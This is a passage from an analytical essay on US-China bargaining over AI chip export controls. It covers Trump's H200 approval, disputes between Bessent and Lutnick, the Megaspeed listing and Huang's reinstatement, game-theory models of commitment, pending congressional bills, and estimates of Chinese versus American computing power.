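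Even Trump's officials may not have known whether he would allow H200 sales to China. On 24 November 2025, Lutnick said the decision was "right on the desk of Donald Trump", with Huang urging him to approve the sales and "an enormous number of other people" calling for caution (Combs, 2025, *Trump to decide if China can buy Nvidia's H200 chip*). Trump approved them two weeks later, but if a Chinese negotiator had asked a US official about the decision in late November, the official could probably only have guessed.

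### Officials who disagree

A president who knows what he wants still needs other people to carry it out. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) compares international talks to a game played at two tables. A leader bargains with foreign governments at one table, and at the other he needs support from domestic groups such as legislators, interest groups or his own agencies. Even without a vote, an agency can defeat a deal by failing to act.

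Putnam calls the set of deals that people at home would accept a "win-set". A large win-set makes agreement easier, but it also lets the other side push for more, since the leader can't plausibly say that people at home would reject the deal. Putnam uses the term "involuntary defection" for cases when a leader makes a promise in good faith but can't keep it because of opposition at home.

In the summer of 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick and other officials confirmed that Nvidia could sell the H20 to China. By the start of August, however, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not issued a single licence, according to Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025). The delay apparently came from disorder rather than defiance, but it left customers waiting for chips all the same. BIS had lost staff, and one official called its backlog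 the longest in more than three decades.

Doubts about whether the US will keep its promises can rule out a deal. If Beijing thinks there is only a 70% chance that US officials will carry out a promise, the relief worth 100 in the earlier example is worth only 70 to Beijing when it decides whether to agree. China would then refuse to give up the 80 that a security-minded president wants, even if it knew exactly what he wanted.

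In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent and Commerce Secretary Lutnick disagreed openly over chips. On 12 November, the White House said Trump had "complete confidence" in Lutnick. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that four departments and agencies, including the Treasury and the Pentagon, had for months supported adding Megaspeed to the Entity List. Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick* quotes him as saying "Commerce has the pen" and "My deputy has been pushing this for months."

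Megaspeed denies diverting Nvidia chips to China and says inspections by BIS, Malaysian authorities and Nvidia found no evidence of violations, according to Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay*. CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that critics ask whether Lutnick's friendship with Huang weakened the Commerce Department's oversight. A person familiar with the department's investigation denied that Nvidia had intervened in it, according to Financial Express.

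Bessent's remark about Nvidia chips in that interview probably matters more for the talks. He said Trump had made it "very clear" that China should not get any Nvidia chip above the A100, according to Hindustan Times, though the Associated Press reported the limit as the H100. Trump had approved the H200, which is more capable than either, eleven months earlier. Bessent may have misspoken, but if he didn't, the leader of the US side in the negotiations believes the president's policy is much stricter than it is.

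### Mixed signals in November

On 16 November, three days after Bessent's interview and days before a summit, BIS restricted remote access to advanced chips. Beijing had good reason to think that the rule reflected the priorities of Trump's officials more than his own, although the timing might have suggested that he put security first. Other officials had directed the rule after a scandal and a Republican defeat in the midterm elections, and Trump had reportedly put off tougher limits.

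Some outside analysts also see the dispute as a sign of conflict within the administration. James Chen of Tamkang University in Taipei told CNA that it looked "more like an internal power struggle" than a broader confrontation with China. According to NDTV, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said officials in Beijing realised that divisions within the administration were driving the new curbs.

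A week later Trump sent a very different signal. Huang had resigned from Nvidia on 12 November after reports of extramarital affairs, including one with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China, although Beijing denies the allegation and Huang says he did not believe she was a spy. On 17 November Nvidia's board said that it had no intention of bringing him back. It reinstated him six days later, after Trump lobbied the directors.

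Trump told CNBC, "I convinced them," referring to Nvidia's directors. He said they had asked whether Jensen Huang's return would threaten national security and that his administration had given them assurances, according to TheWrap's *Trump Reportedly Joined Nvidia Board Meeting to Push for Jensen Huang's Return*. Huang denies that the president pressured the board, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

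On the same day that Trump helped to restore the best-known advocate of selling chips to China, his Commerce Department's BIS put Megaspeed, one of Nvidia's large customers, on the Entity List.

Trump's intervention was more informative than his remarks about Blackwell because it was politically risky. He defended Huang while members of both parties were demanding answers about smuggled chips. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official now at Georgetown University, told The Straits Times that it was "a huge victory" for the Chinese because it showed that Trump "believes in tech exports to China".

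That goes a little too far, because a president could want Huang at Nvidia and still refuse to sell Blackwells to China. *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026) reports that Trump feared Huang's departure was hurting the stock market, and that the United States could fall behind China if a Chinese company hired him. When CNBC asked whether the fall in Nvidia's share price had influenced him, Trump said, "Probably so, but the bigger impact was the long term" (Gioino, 2026, *'Totally involved': Trump says 'I convinced' Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang*).

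Trump also has a financial interest in Nvidia, with disclosed holdings worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025. The White House says that outside institutions manage his portfolio and that neither he nor his family directs the investments, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Admits He Personally Pushed to Reinstate NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*.

The worked example leaves out the stock market, which seems to matter to Trump apart from trade and security. A Chinese negotiator who took this into account would find it even harder to estimate the least Trump would accept, because that might fall whenever Nvidia's shares did. But if Wilder is right about how Beijing read the episode, Trump weakened his own position, since the more confident China is that he favours sales, the less reason it has to offer more than 20.

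### Why Beijing deals with Trump and waits

Putnam argues that foreign governments prefer to negotiate with a head of government because he can usually deliver more at home than his subordinates can. Trump fits this pattern because he can order Commerce to change a chip rule and Bessent apparently can't. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, told CNA that Beijing still sees Trump as a check on harder-line voices in Washington.

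Xi has put considerable effort into the relationship. When Trump landed in Shenzhen on 18 November, Xi met him at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking office. Chen said that Trump "desperately needed a win" after the midterms and that Xi gave him a stage. Putnam's theory predicts this kind of help, because a leader who is popular at home can get more deals accepted there, which also benefits the other side.

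Zhou Mi of China's Commerce Ministry told The Straits Times that Beijing recognises US agencies have "different practices" and wants to uphold what the two presidents agreed. That position lets Beijing object to the remote-access rule without accusing Trump of breaking his word. Wilder thought China could have announced the extension of its minerals suspension several days early as a message to Trump, though he also thought China had probably planned the extension before Huang's return.

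Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, said that Chinese officials see an internal fight in Washington and "don't really know who they can talk to". She was discussing talks on AI safety, but chip talks face much the same problem. Such complaints may be partly tactical. Putnam points out that a negotiator can gain by exaggerating his doubts about the other side's ability to deliver, because the other side may then offer more to reassure him.

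China's behaviour broadly matches the example in which the president keeps changing what he wants in return. Beijing has not publicly offered more for relief on memory or chipmaking machines, even though Washington has never granted any. It has kept the talks going and left its own retaliation suspended. But this is weak evidence about how China reads Trump, because Beijing would act in much the same way if it had decided that Washington would never ease those controls or that the relief was not worth larger concessions.

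Waiting also hurts China. Chinese companies are already losing access to rented chips, and Garcia Herrero thinks China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". She advised Xi's team to "negotiate night and day" with the friendlier parts of the administration before the December meeting. Trump may also be able to deliver less next year because Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Guo said Trump was already less able to deliver on his promises.

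### Does unpredictability win concessions?

Bessent has defended Trump's unpredictability as a deliberate tactic. In April 2025 he said of the tariffs, "In game theory, it's called strategic uncertainty," meaning that a negotiator should not reveal the terms he will finally accept. *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work* (Seitz and Talmadge, 2025) compares this with what Richard Nixon called the madman theory. If two drivers race towards each other, the sensible one will swerve when he believes the other is too reckless to care about a crash. A leader who seems indifferent to the consequences can therefore make threats that nobody would believe from a more cautious one.

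Research gives this idea modest support. In *Madman or Mad Genius?*, Schwartz (2023) ran five survey experiments and found that a leader seen as mad has a limited advantage in bargaining with foreign adversaries. But the reputation also does the leader significant harm at home, which could cancel out the advantage. These results are more favourable to the idea than most earlier work, but survey answers are only a rough guide to what Xi would do.

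Seitz and Talmadge think the tactic usually fails, partly because few leaders can convince others that they don't care about costs. Trump backed away from his most extreme tariffs after markets fell in April 2025, and he later called the trade war with China unsustainable at its current level. Some people on Wall Street called this pattern "TACO", for "Trump Always Chickens Out".

Erratic behaviour can also make a leader's signals hard to interpret. In 1969 Nixon put some US nuclear forces on alert, hoping that a frightened Soviet Union would press North Vietnam to make concessions. Soviet officials eventually noticed the alert but couldn't work out what it meant, and there is some evidence that they connected it with their border conflict with China. The remote-access rule was similarly unclear to Beijing. It could have been a warning from Trump, a response to the Megaspeed scandal or a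 victory for one part of his administration over another.

Seitz and Talmadge make the objection to the madman theory that matters most for chips. They argue that a leader who keeps changing his demands gives the other side no reason to concede, because he may ask for more afterwards. A US concession on chips is a promise to allow sales to China, and the president's unpredictability makes that promise less valuable. Unpredictability might also make his tariff threats more frightening, so the madman theory could be right about tariffs but a poor guide to trading chip relief.

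In the worked example, uncertainty alone gains a president nothing. If China thinks he is equally likely to be trade-minded or security-minded, it offers 20, which a trade-minded president barely accepts and a security-minded one refuses, so neither does better than with no deal. A president gains only when China is more than 75% sure that he is security-minded. He can convince China of this by appearing consistently tough, and approving the H200 and rescuing Huang did not help Trump appear that way.

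Perhaps the best evidence that unpredictability helps Washington is China's restraint since November. China threatened countermeasures over the remote-access rule but has so far taken none. Fear of how Trump might respond could be part of the reason, but Chinese analysts and outside observers mostly say that Beijing is trying to protect its relationship with him. The record of 2025 is mixed. China responded to that spring's tariffs by requiring licences for rare-earth exports, and it still requires them. It suspended its wider October controls after Trump threatened a further 100% tariff over them. But Washington suspended the affiliates rule and cut a tariff under the same truce, so the threat alone may not explain China's concession.

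Frankel argues in *Speak Loudly, Carry a Small Stick* that Trump is predictable. In his account, Trump treats China as a business counterparty and usually puts a deal ahead of security when the two conflict. Frankel's examples include the relief for ZTE in 2018 and Trump's offer that year to intervene in the prosecution of Huawei's chief financial officer if it would help close a trade deal. Frankel also writes that Trump's periods of pressure on China rarely last more than a few weeks. If that is right, Beijing should be fairly sure that it is facing the trade-minded president and should keep its offers low.

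Frankel's account fits the H20 and H200 well but Blackwell badly, because Nvidia pushed hard for Blackwell sales and Trump never agreed to them. It also doesn't explain why the controls on memory and chipmaking machines have stayed in place through every round of talks.

Trump's view of which chips China may buy has been fairly steady for a year, and much of the confusion in November 2026 came from his officials. The confusion doesn't look deliberate, since a strategy of unpredictability would hardly require the Treasury secretary to criticise the Commerce Department on television or misstate the president's chip policy. Beijing still doesn't know what Trump would want in exchange for concessions, and he may not have decided. Lutnick has agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, according to a CBS News report cited by Financial Express, so Beijing may hear another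 version of US chip policy four days before Trump and Xi are due to meet.

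## Would a deal on chips last?

A small deal would probably last because, as in the current truce, each government would keep its promises for a few months in the expectation of another exchange. A large one-off swap, such as a big shipment of Nvidia chips now for rare earths over several years, probably would not last, because Beijing would have less to lose by withholding the minerals once it had the chips. Congress is also close to passing three bills that would temporarily stop Trump from offering the best chips and make it harder for him to promise older ones.

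### Why either side might break its word

Fearon gives a second reason why governments fail to reach deals that would benefit them both, and he calls it a commitment problem. Each side knows the other may gain by breaking the agreement later, and no court can force either to comply.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every month the United States licenses chips that are worth 10 to China, and loses 6 in advantage by doing so. In return, China ships minerals that are worth 10 to the United States, and loses 6 in leverage. Each side gains a net 4 a month. A side that takes its delivery and sends nothing gains 10 that month, but the other side then stops trading with it.

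Cheating therefore brings an extra 6 now but loses 4 in every later month. If the chance of another month of trade is always p, the expected total of those later losses is 4p/(1 − p).

| Chance of another month | Expected future gain from honest trade | Extra gain from cheating now |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 6 |
| 60% | 6 | 6 |
| 80% | 16 | 6 |

Below 60%, both sides do better by cheating. If they instead swapped ten months' worth of goods at once, a cheat would save 60 and have no future trade to lose. A deal with a fixed end date is also fragile unless both sides expect to renew it. Neither side has a reason to deliver in the final month, so neither has much reason to deliver in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier month back to the first.

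### What each side could take back

| Concession | What the receiver keeps if the deal ends | What the other side can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips, such as the H200 | Every chip delivered | Licences for later shipments |
| HBM | Every stack delivered, including any in storage | Licences for later shipments |
| Chipmaking machines | The machines | Maintenance and later sales |
| Rented computing power | Models already trained | Access to the chips |
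| Suspension of the affiliates rule | Goods already bought | Permission for later purchases |
| Rare earths and other minerals | Material not yet used | Later shipments |

Chips last for years, but manufacturers soon use up their magnets. If the two sides traded chips for minerals every month, China's stock of computing power would grow, while the United States would have little left over unless it bought extra minerals to store.

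Rented computing power is easier to take back than chips. A data centre in Malaysia could cut off a Chinese customer on the day its licence ended, although the customer would keep any model it had finished training. Chipmaking machines fall in between, because the factory keeps them but they need regular maintenance to run well. A president who wanted to be able to respond if China broke its promises would therefore do better to offer rentals or maintenance than chips. US policy on rentals has moved the other way. BIS restricted them in November, while H200 chips remained open to licensing.

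### Suspensions instead of promises

The controls that each government suspended at Busan return unless it extends the suspension. A government that thinks the other is cheating can let its suspension expire without writing a new rule, and by then the other side will have received only a few months of benefits.

The latest extension lasts two months, while the original Busan suspensions lasted a year. China's suspension of its minerals ban runs 17 days longer than the rest of the truce, so if the talks fail on 10 January, Beijing will still be able to withdraw that suspension or renew it as a gesture.

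Short suspensions limit what either side can gain by cheating, but the truce could also collapse at each deadline. If every renewal had a 95% chance of success, a truce renewed once a year would have a 95% chance of surviving the year, while one renewed six times a year would have about a 74% chance (0.95⁶).

Deadlines also let each side ask for something new in return for the same concession. They make suspensions less useful to companies, which can't plan a data centre or a magnet plant around two months of permission. Any exporter that stopped sales this autumn in case the affiliates rule returned lost business unnecessarily.

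### A promise that nobody published

Dates work only for measures that both governments have named. China's Commerce Ministry said that November's remote-access rule ran counter to the leaders' understandings, and it called for a return to consultation, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Neither government has published any understanding that would have barred the rule.

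The ministry had made a similar complaint in June, when the Pentagon moved to list some Chinese firms as "military companies". The ministry said Washington had ignored the consensus the two presidents reached in Beijing, according to People's Daily Online's *China firmly opposes U.S. listing certain Chinese firms as "military companies"* (2026).

But China has introduced new controls during the truce. In August it tightened its review of drone and drone-part exports to the United States and stopped US certification bodies from inspecting Chinese factories, among other measures. Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026) reports that China described these measures as a response to US restrictions. In October it proposed banning or restricting exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, and issued new controls on drones, tunnel-boring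 machines and dredgers. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports that China called October's controls "precise and limited".

If Trump and Xi had agreed to stop all new controls, China would have broken the agreement too. Perhaps each government thinks the understanding covers the other's measures but not its own. That is dangerous because the threat of retaliation preserves a deal only if both sides agree on what counts as a breach. If Beijing answered the remote-access rule by stopping rare earth exports, Washington would probably conclude that Beijing had broken the truce first, and would retaliate.

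So far Beijing has avoided this. Its August measures hurt some American businesses but left the mineral suspensions in place. Washington would find it difficult to promise in writing not to add controls, because that would prevent BIS from closing loopholes or listing smugglers, and Greer says such controls are not negotiable. A promise to give notice of new rules would be easier to make and to check, though it would give Chinese buyers time to stock up.

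### Congress tries again

Congress nearly limited the president's freedom to allow chip exports in 2025. The GAIN AI Act, championed by Republican Senator Jim Banks, would have required US chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Senate passed it in October as part of its defence bill. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators left it out of the final text released on 7 December (Mondaq, *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation*, 2025). Trump announced H200 sales to China the next day. BIS later made exporters certify that H200 sales would not delay American orders, but it can drop that condition without Congress's approval.

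Banks's next bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would restrict sales of the best chips and give Congress a say over sales of others. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 2 in January (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). In July, senators added it to their defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop smuggling, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines from allied countries (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026; *Tech*, 2026, a news report reposted by his office).

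Nvidia and AMD again asked the administration to get provisions removed from the defense bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. They had less success this time. By November, the Nvidia scandal had persuaded leaders of both parties to support tighter limits. The White House supplied wording on remote access for the OVERWATCH Act but did not endorse the three bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

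On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach all three bills to the final NDAA, Eastland reports. Congressional leaders had not released the text by the next day. They may combine the NDAA with a bill to keep the government open after 11 December (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). The package could still stall over an unrelated dispute about limits on military operations against Iran.

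Trump would find such a package hard to veto. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects him to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military funding, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*. If Congress meets its deadline, new limits on what Trump may offer Xi could be in place three days before the two meet.

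Trump probably wouldn't get better terms by waiting for the new Congress on 3 January. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. That gives Republican leaders a reason to set their own terms now, as The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* points out. But Trump could veto a separate chip bill next year more easily than a defence bill this month. Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override him, if everyone voted.

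### What a president could still offer

| Bill | Main restriction | What a president could still offer China |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips and limits remote access to advanced chips | H200-class chips, after notice to Congress |
| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad | Any chip that other rules allow, with tracking |
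| MATCH Act | Extends restrictions on chipmaking machines to allied suppliers | Licences to service restricted machines |

Banks introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) in April, and its details may have changed since. The April text would require BIS to refuse every licence for data-centre chips with total processing performance of 21,000 or more, the same ceiling as in the January rule on H200s. For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the limit is 4,800. This lower limit would rule out the weakened Blackwell that Trump considered in August 2025 and most other new chips designed for China. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt, so some powerful graphics cards might remain available.

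The April text treats the H200 differently, cancelling existing licences and making BIS refuse new ones until two weeks after the administration gives Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. After that, BIS must send Congress each proposed licence at least 30 days before approving it. It must also certify, among other things, that the sale will not help China's military or reduce the US lead in total computing power. HBM sold on its own appears to fall under the same rules, because the text covers the whole control category in which BIS placed that memory in 2024.

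In the House version, Congress could block a licence by passing a joint resolution. The president could veto the resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale he wanted. Khawam (2026) explains in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that the bill copies the law on arms sales. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales under that law, and none has blocked a sale. A president could therefore still offer H200s, but he would have to defend each licence in Congress.

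Reports differ on how long the ban on the best chips would last. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) said the House version would ban sales for at least two years. The July report reposted by Banks's office said senators had shortened this to 18 months, and Eastland says the current term is at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues say the updated bill would ban the sales permanently.

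Both descriptions may be right. The ban in the April text has no end date, but BIS may change the performance limits starting 24 months after the administration submits its strategy. It must first consult Congress, win a majority vote on an interagency committee and find that the change would not harm national security. If the final bill only shortens the wait to 18 months, the ban would be permanent unless officials later raised the limits.

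The final text will affect what Trump can promise. If he submitted the strategy in January 2027, an 18-month wait would end in July 2028, six months before he leaves office. A 24-month wait would end in January 2029, as his term ends. He said in November that the United States might sell Blackwells in two or three years, so an 18-month wait would barely limit that plan. If the text gives officials no power to change the limits, only Congress could lift the ban.

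The Chip Security Act could make US chips less attractive to Beijing, which already worries about tracking and remote shutdown, but it would not stop US negotiators from offering them.

### Allied machines and Chinese penalties

Under the MATCH Act, US officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then apply US controls to foreign companies. An earlier version would have banned ASML and similar companies from servicing restricted machines already in China. The current version would require them to get US permission, according to Eastland.

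This change gives a president something useful to trade. He could license maintenance for a few months at a time and stop if China held back minerals. The affected factories would then have growing trouble keeping their machines running, a pressure somewhat like the one a magnet shortage puts on carmakers. Licensing maintenance would also be risky, since it would help China make more chips while the deal lasted.

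He would also need allied governments to cooperate. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. If Washington persuaded the Dutch government to restrict ASML's business and then relaxed the rules in return for Chinese soybean purchases, Dutch officials would have good reason to resist the next request. Allied companies would have reason to resent a deal that eased limits on Nvidia but not on them.

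Beijing can put pressure on the same companies. Mondaq's *Caught In The Crossfire* (2026) describes two Chinese decrees that allow penalties against foreign companies that disrupt supplies to Chinese customers, or that follow foreign rules China considers improper after being ordered not to. If Washington refused ASML a service licence, the US could penalise the company for repairing a machine, and China could penalise it for not doing so. The decrees came without detailed guidelines, so it is hard to say how often officials would use them.

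### Would a law weaken the US hand?

In January, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post saying that the OVERWATCH Act "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China", according to Roll Call. A president cannot get anything in return for Blackwell chips if the law stops him from allowing their sale. Khawam adds that a ban can outlast the reasons for it because Congress is slow to change laws. He sees a strong case for letting Congress review sales of the best chips too, since a president could then quietly withdraw a proposal that Congress disliked.

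Supporters of the bill say it protects Trump's own policy. A law would make his refusal to sell Blackwells easier to believe. In the earlier bargaining example, Beijing could not tell a security-minded president from a trade-minded one who was bluffing. With a law in place, Beijing wouldn't need to know which he was, at least for the best chips, and it would have less reason to turn down other offers in the hope of getting Blackwells.

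However, a believable refusal doesn't bring concessions by itself. The president must still have something else to offer. By Putnam's argument, the president might get more for H200s by telling Xi that Congress would reject a deal that gave the US too little. But Xi's advisers would know that Congress probably doesn't have the votes to block the sale.

Washington would lose little from the law on Blackwells, since Trump has refused for a year to sell them and has never said what he would want in return. The law would do more damage to the value of US promises. If the final text cancels existing licences, as the April version does, it would void any unused approvals for the nearly 880,000 chips BIS had cleared. China had not let most of those chips in, so it would lose little immediately, but it would have good reason to offer less for the next US licence.

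As reported, none of the three bills would write the affiliates rule into law, set tariffs or determine which companies BIS adds to the Entity List. Washington has so far traded or held back mostly these measures, so talks like those of the past eighteen months could continue.

A president could also offer to enforce the new laws weakly. The Business Times warns that laws "the executive implements reluctantly tend to bend", and both parties say that BIS lacks experts. Trump could press allies less hard or approve maintenance licences generously. But Beijing would find it hard to check whether he kept such a promise, and from January a Democratic Congress could investigate it.

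## Should chip controls be negotiable?

Washington could reasonably bargain over the timing of some company listings and small, capped sales of older chips. Easing controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or chipmaking machines is much harder to justify, because both would help China make its own processors and Beijing has offered nothing to make up for that. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives both sides of the argument some support. The controls have probably put Chinese AI models months rather than years behind American ones, and the sales Washington allowed have not persuaded Beijing to rely on American chips.

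### The case for refusing

An H200 chip can run a shopping assistant or analyse satellite images, and the seller can't easily check which. Council on Foreign Relations analysts call controls on AI chips the only US policy that can slow China's progress in AI. If they are right, Washington will have no other way to slow it after trading the controls away.

Controls that mostly limit Chinese companies can also limit China's army, even though the army needs only a small part of the country's chips and Beijing could give it first call on Huawei's. A strong commercial industry produces better models, which the army can then use. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how this advantage grows as more chips lead to better products, which bring in revenue to pay for more research. It notes that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research, not for training or running its public models.

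Washington also can't recall a chip after delivery, though the chip becomes less useful with age. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) found that developers had used recent generations of chips to train leading models for about four years, and predicted that this period would shorten because Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every year. An H200, a 2024 design, might therefore be useful for training leading models until about 2028. It could be used to run trained models for users for much longer.

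Trading chip controls could also weaken cooperation with allies. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, published just after the H20 reversal in July 2025, predicted that US trading partners would put off commitments that might anger Beijing while a US-China bargain looked possible. Malaysia's response to US pressure suggests that direct pressure can still work. Malaysia began requiring export permits for AI chips after Washington threatened to restrict Malaysia's own supply, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. But Malaysia mostly gave up trade in other countries' chips, whereas the Netherlands and Japan would be giving up sales by their own companies.

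The last objection is that one concession invites demands for another. Rhodium Group argued that once Washington had shown it would bargain over technology controls, Beijing might as well press for more. Within a month, Chinese officials had reportedly asked for HBM, and in October China announced its broadest rare-earth controls. But China also asked for relief in 2023 and banned gallium exports in 2024, when Washington was refusing to trade anything, so refusing to bargain doesn't stop China from applying pressure either.

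### The case for trading some

Supporters of a trade think the controls are losing value anyway. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concluded that controls could "at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, not stop them". The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* adds that substitutes tend to last once they exist. Suppose a control is worth 100 to Washington today and loses 30% of its value each year. In three years it will be worth about 34, so an offer of 50 now is worth considering.

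However, Beijing will offer less for relief from a control that it expects to outgrow. Some concessions would also make the controls lose their value sooner. Selling HBM or chipmaking machines would help China build its own substitutes, while selling finished chips mostly would not.

Rare earths give supporters a better argument because it does not depend on a forecast about Huawei. Arms makers need the metals too, so security is at stake on both sides of the bargain. A president who refused every chip concession during a magnet shortage would be putting a lead in AI ahead of weapons production. But Washington has already made concessions in exchange for rare earths that China only partly delivered. A stockpile would protect the United States for longer than a deal would, though much of the material would have to come from China.

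Some supporters also see Chinese dependence as useful in itself. Michael McFaul argues in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that China's leaders would lose more by invading Taiwan because their country relies on the world economy. This argument applies to chips only if Beijing lets China become reliant on foreign ones.

### Which controls have a price?

Rhodium Group separates "foundational" controls, which limit China's chip and AI development, from "transactional" ones, which Washington uses to bargain. Its main foundational example is the controls on chipmaking machines, and its clearest transactional one is the brief restriction on chip-design software in 2025.

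The two kinds of control warrant very different concessions in return. Washington had no software restriction until May 2025, so it could drop the restriction for almost any useful supply of magnets and still gain from the trade. Beijing knew this, and could offer to ease a recent measure of its own. If Washington gave up a foundational control, it would lose an advantage that might otherwise last for years, so Beijing's concession would have to last about as long.

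Real controls are hard to sort this way because officials can change their account of what a control was for. Rhodium Group noted that US officials first described the H20 ban as a bargaining chip in July 2025, three months after they imposed it. The firm also listed the affiliates rule, then still a draft, among measures that fitted a strategy of containing China, but Washington traded the rule away that autumn.

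Treating a control as transactional also encourages governments to create more of them. If Washington can get magnets by withdrawing a five-week-old rule, both it and Beijing have a reason to write new ones. It is more useful to judge a control by what China could build without it. Withdrawing the software rule returned Chinese chip designers to where they had been in early May, but withdrawing the HBM rule would let Huawei make processors that it can't make now.

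### How far ahead are American chips?

A country's computing power depends on how good its chips are and how many it has. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire explains that developers can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, up to a point.

On paper, Nvidia's H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's Ascend 910C, according to the Institute for Progress. The gap is probably wider in use. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek researchers concluded that the 910C performed 60% as well as the older H100.

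Estimates for newer American chips vary more. Epoch AI put the B200, a Blackwell chip, at about three times the performance of the 910C. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Part of the difference may come from how analysts measure speed. Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which are faster to multiply than 8-bit ones but cause more errors. The B300, Nvidia's flagship Blackwell chip, is three times as fast when measured at 4 bits instead of 8. In December 2025 the Institute for Progress knew of no leading company training large models at 4 bits.

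The gap in production is much larger. The Institute for Progress forecast that China would make only 1% to 2% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026, counting chips that Taiwan makes for American companies. According to the news agency SANA (2026), it has since forecast that China will add the equivalent of about 1.3 million H100s in 2027 and the United States more than 50 times as much.

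Huawei is nevertheless ahead of its own schedule. In 2025 it did not plan to match the H200 until the last quarter of 2027, but it now says its Ascend 960DT training chip will be available in the first quarter of that year, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). Its supply of logic dies could also grow substantially. Patel and colleagues calculated that the chipmaker SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. The argument that controls lose value therefore applies fairly well to processor design but poorly to memory, because the shortage of HBM is the main limit on Huawei's output.

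### What would sales add?

The Institute for Progress, which favours tight controls, produced the most detailed estimates comparing how much computing power the US and China would each gain from chips made in 2026.

| Policy | US lead, counting at 8 bits | US lead, counting at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 21 times | 49 times |
| Unlimited H200 sales | 1.3 to 4.0 times | 2.1 to 6.7 times |

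The institute estimated what Chinese companies would spend, allowed for up to $15 billion in government subsidies, and worked out how many H200s the money would buy. It assumed that a dollar spent on an H200 cluster buys about 70% as much training as one spent on a B300 cluster. In some cases it also assumed that factories could not expand, so chips for China displaced chips for American customers. The low figures in each range come from the cases with the highest Chinese demand.

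A separate Institute for Progress study looked at the B30A, a weakened Blackwell chip proposed for China. It estimated that unlimited sales would cut the US lead from 31 times to less than four times, and in the most aggressive case would put China slightly ahead.

These studies show what Washington would risk by removing the limits altogether. They are much less useful for judging the sales it allowed, because they cover one year's production, not each country's whole stock, and assume that Beijing lets companies buy. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the January rule could permit at most about a million chips. The institute also estimated that China had the equivalent of about 4.6 million H100s in October 2026. If an H200 counts as one H100, a million would add 22% to that stock, the nearly 880,000 that BIS approved would add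 19%, and the 200,000 that Beijing was reportedly prepared to admit would add about 4%.

The number of chips therefore matters at least as much as the decision to allow them, as the Carnegie Endowment argued when Trump approved the H200. A quota of 100,000 chips is a much smaller concession than unlimited sales.

According to ServerNews, the institute forecasts 8.8 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2027, about 65% of them from American-designed chips. It expects chips rented abroad to supply nearly a third of the total and smuggled chips another 7%. If all the rented and smuggled chips are American designs, roughly a quarter of the total would come from American-designed chips obtained in other ways.

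| Where China's computing power would come from | Millions of H100 equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| American chips rented abroad | 2.8 | 32% |
| Smuggled American chips | 0.6 | 7% |
| Other American chips, mostly legal purchases | 2.3 | 26% |
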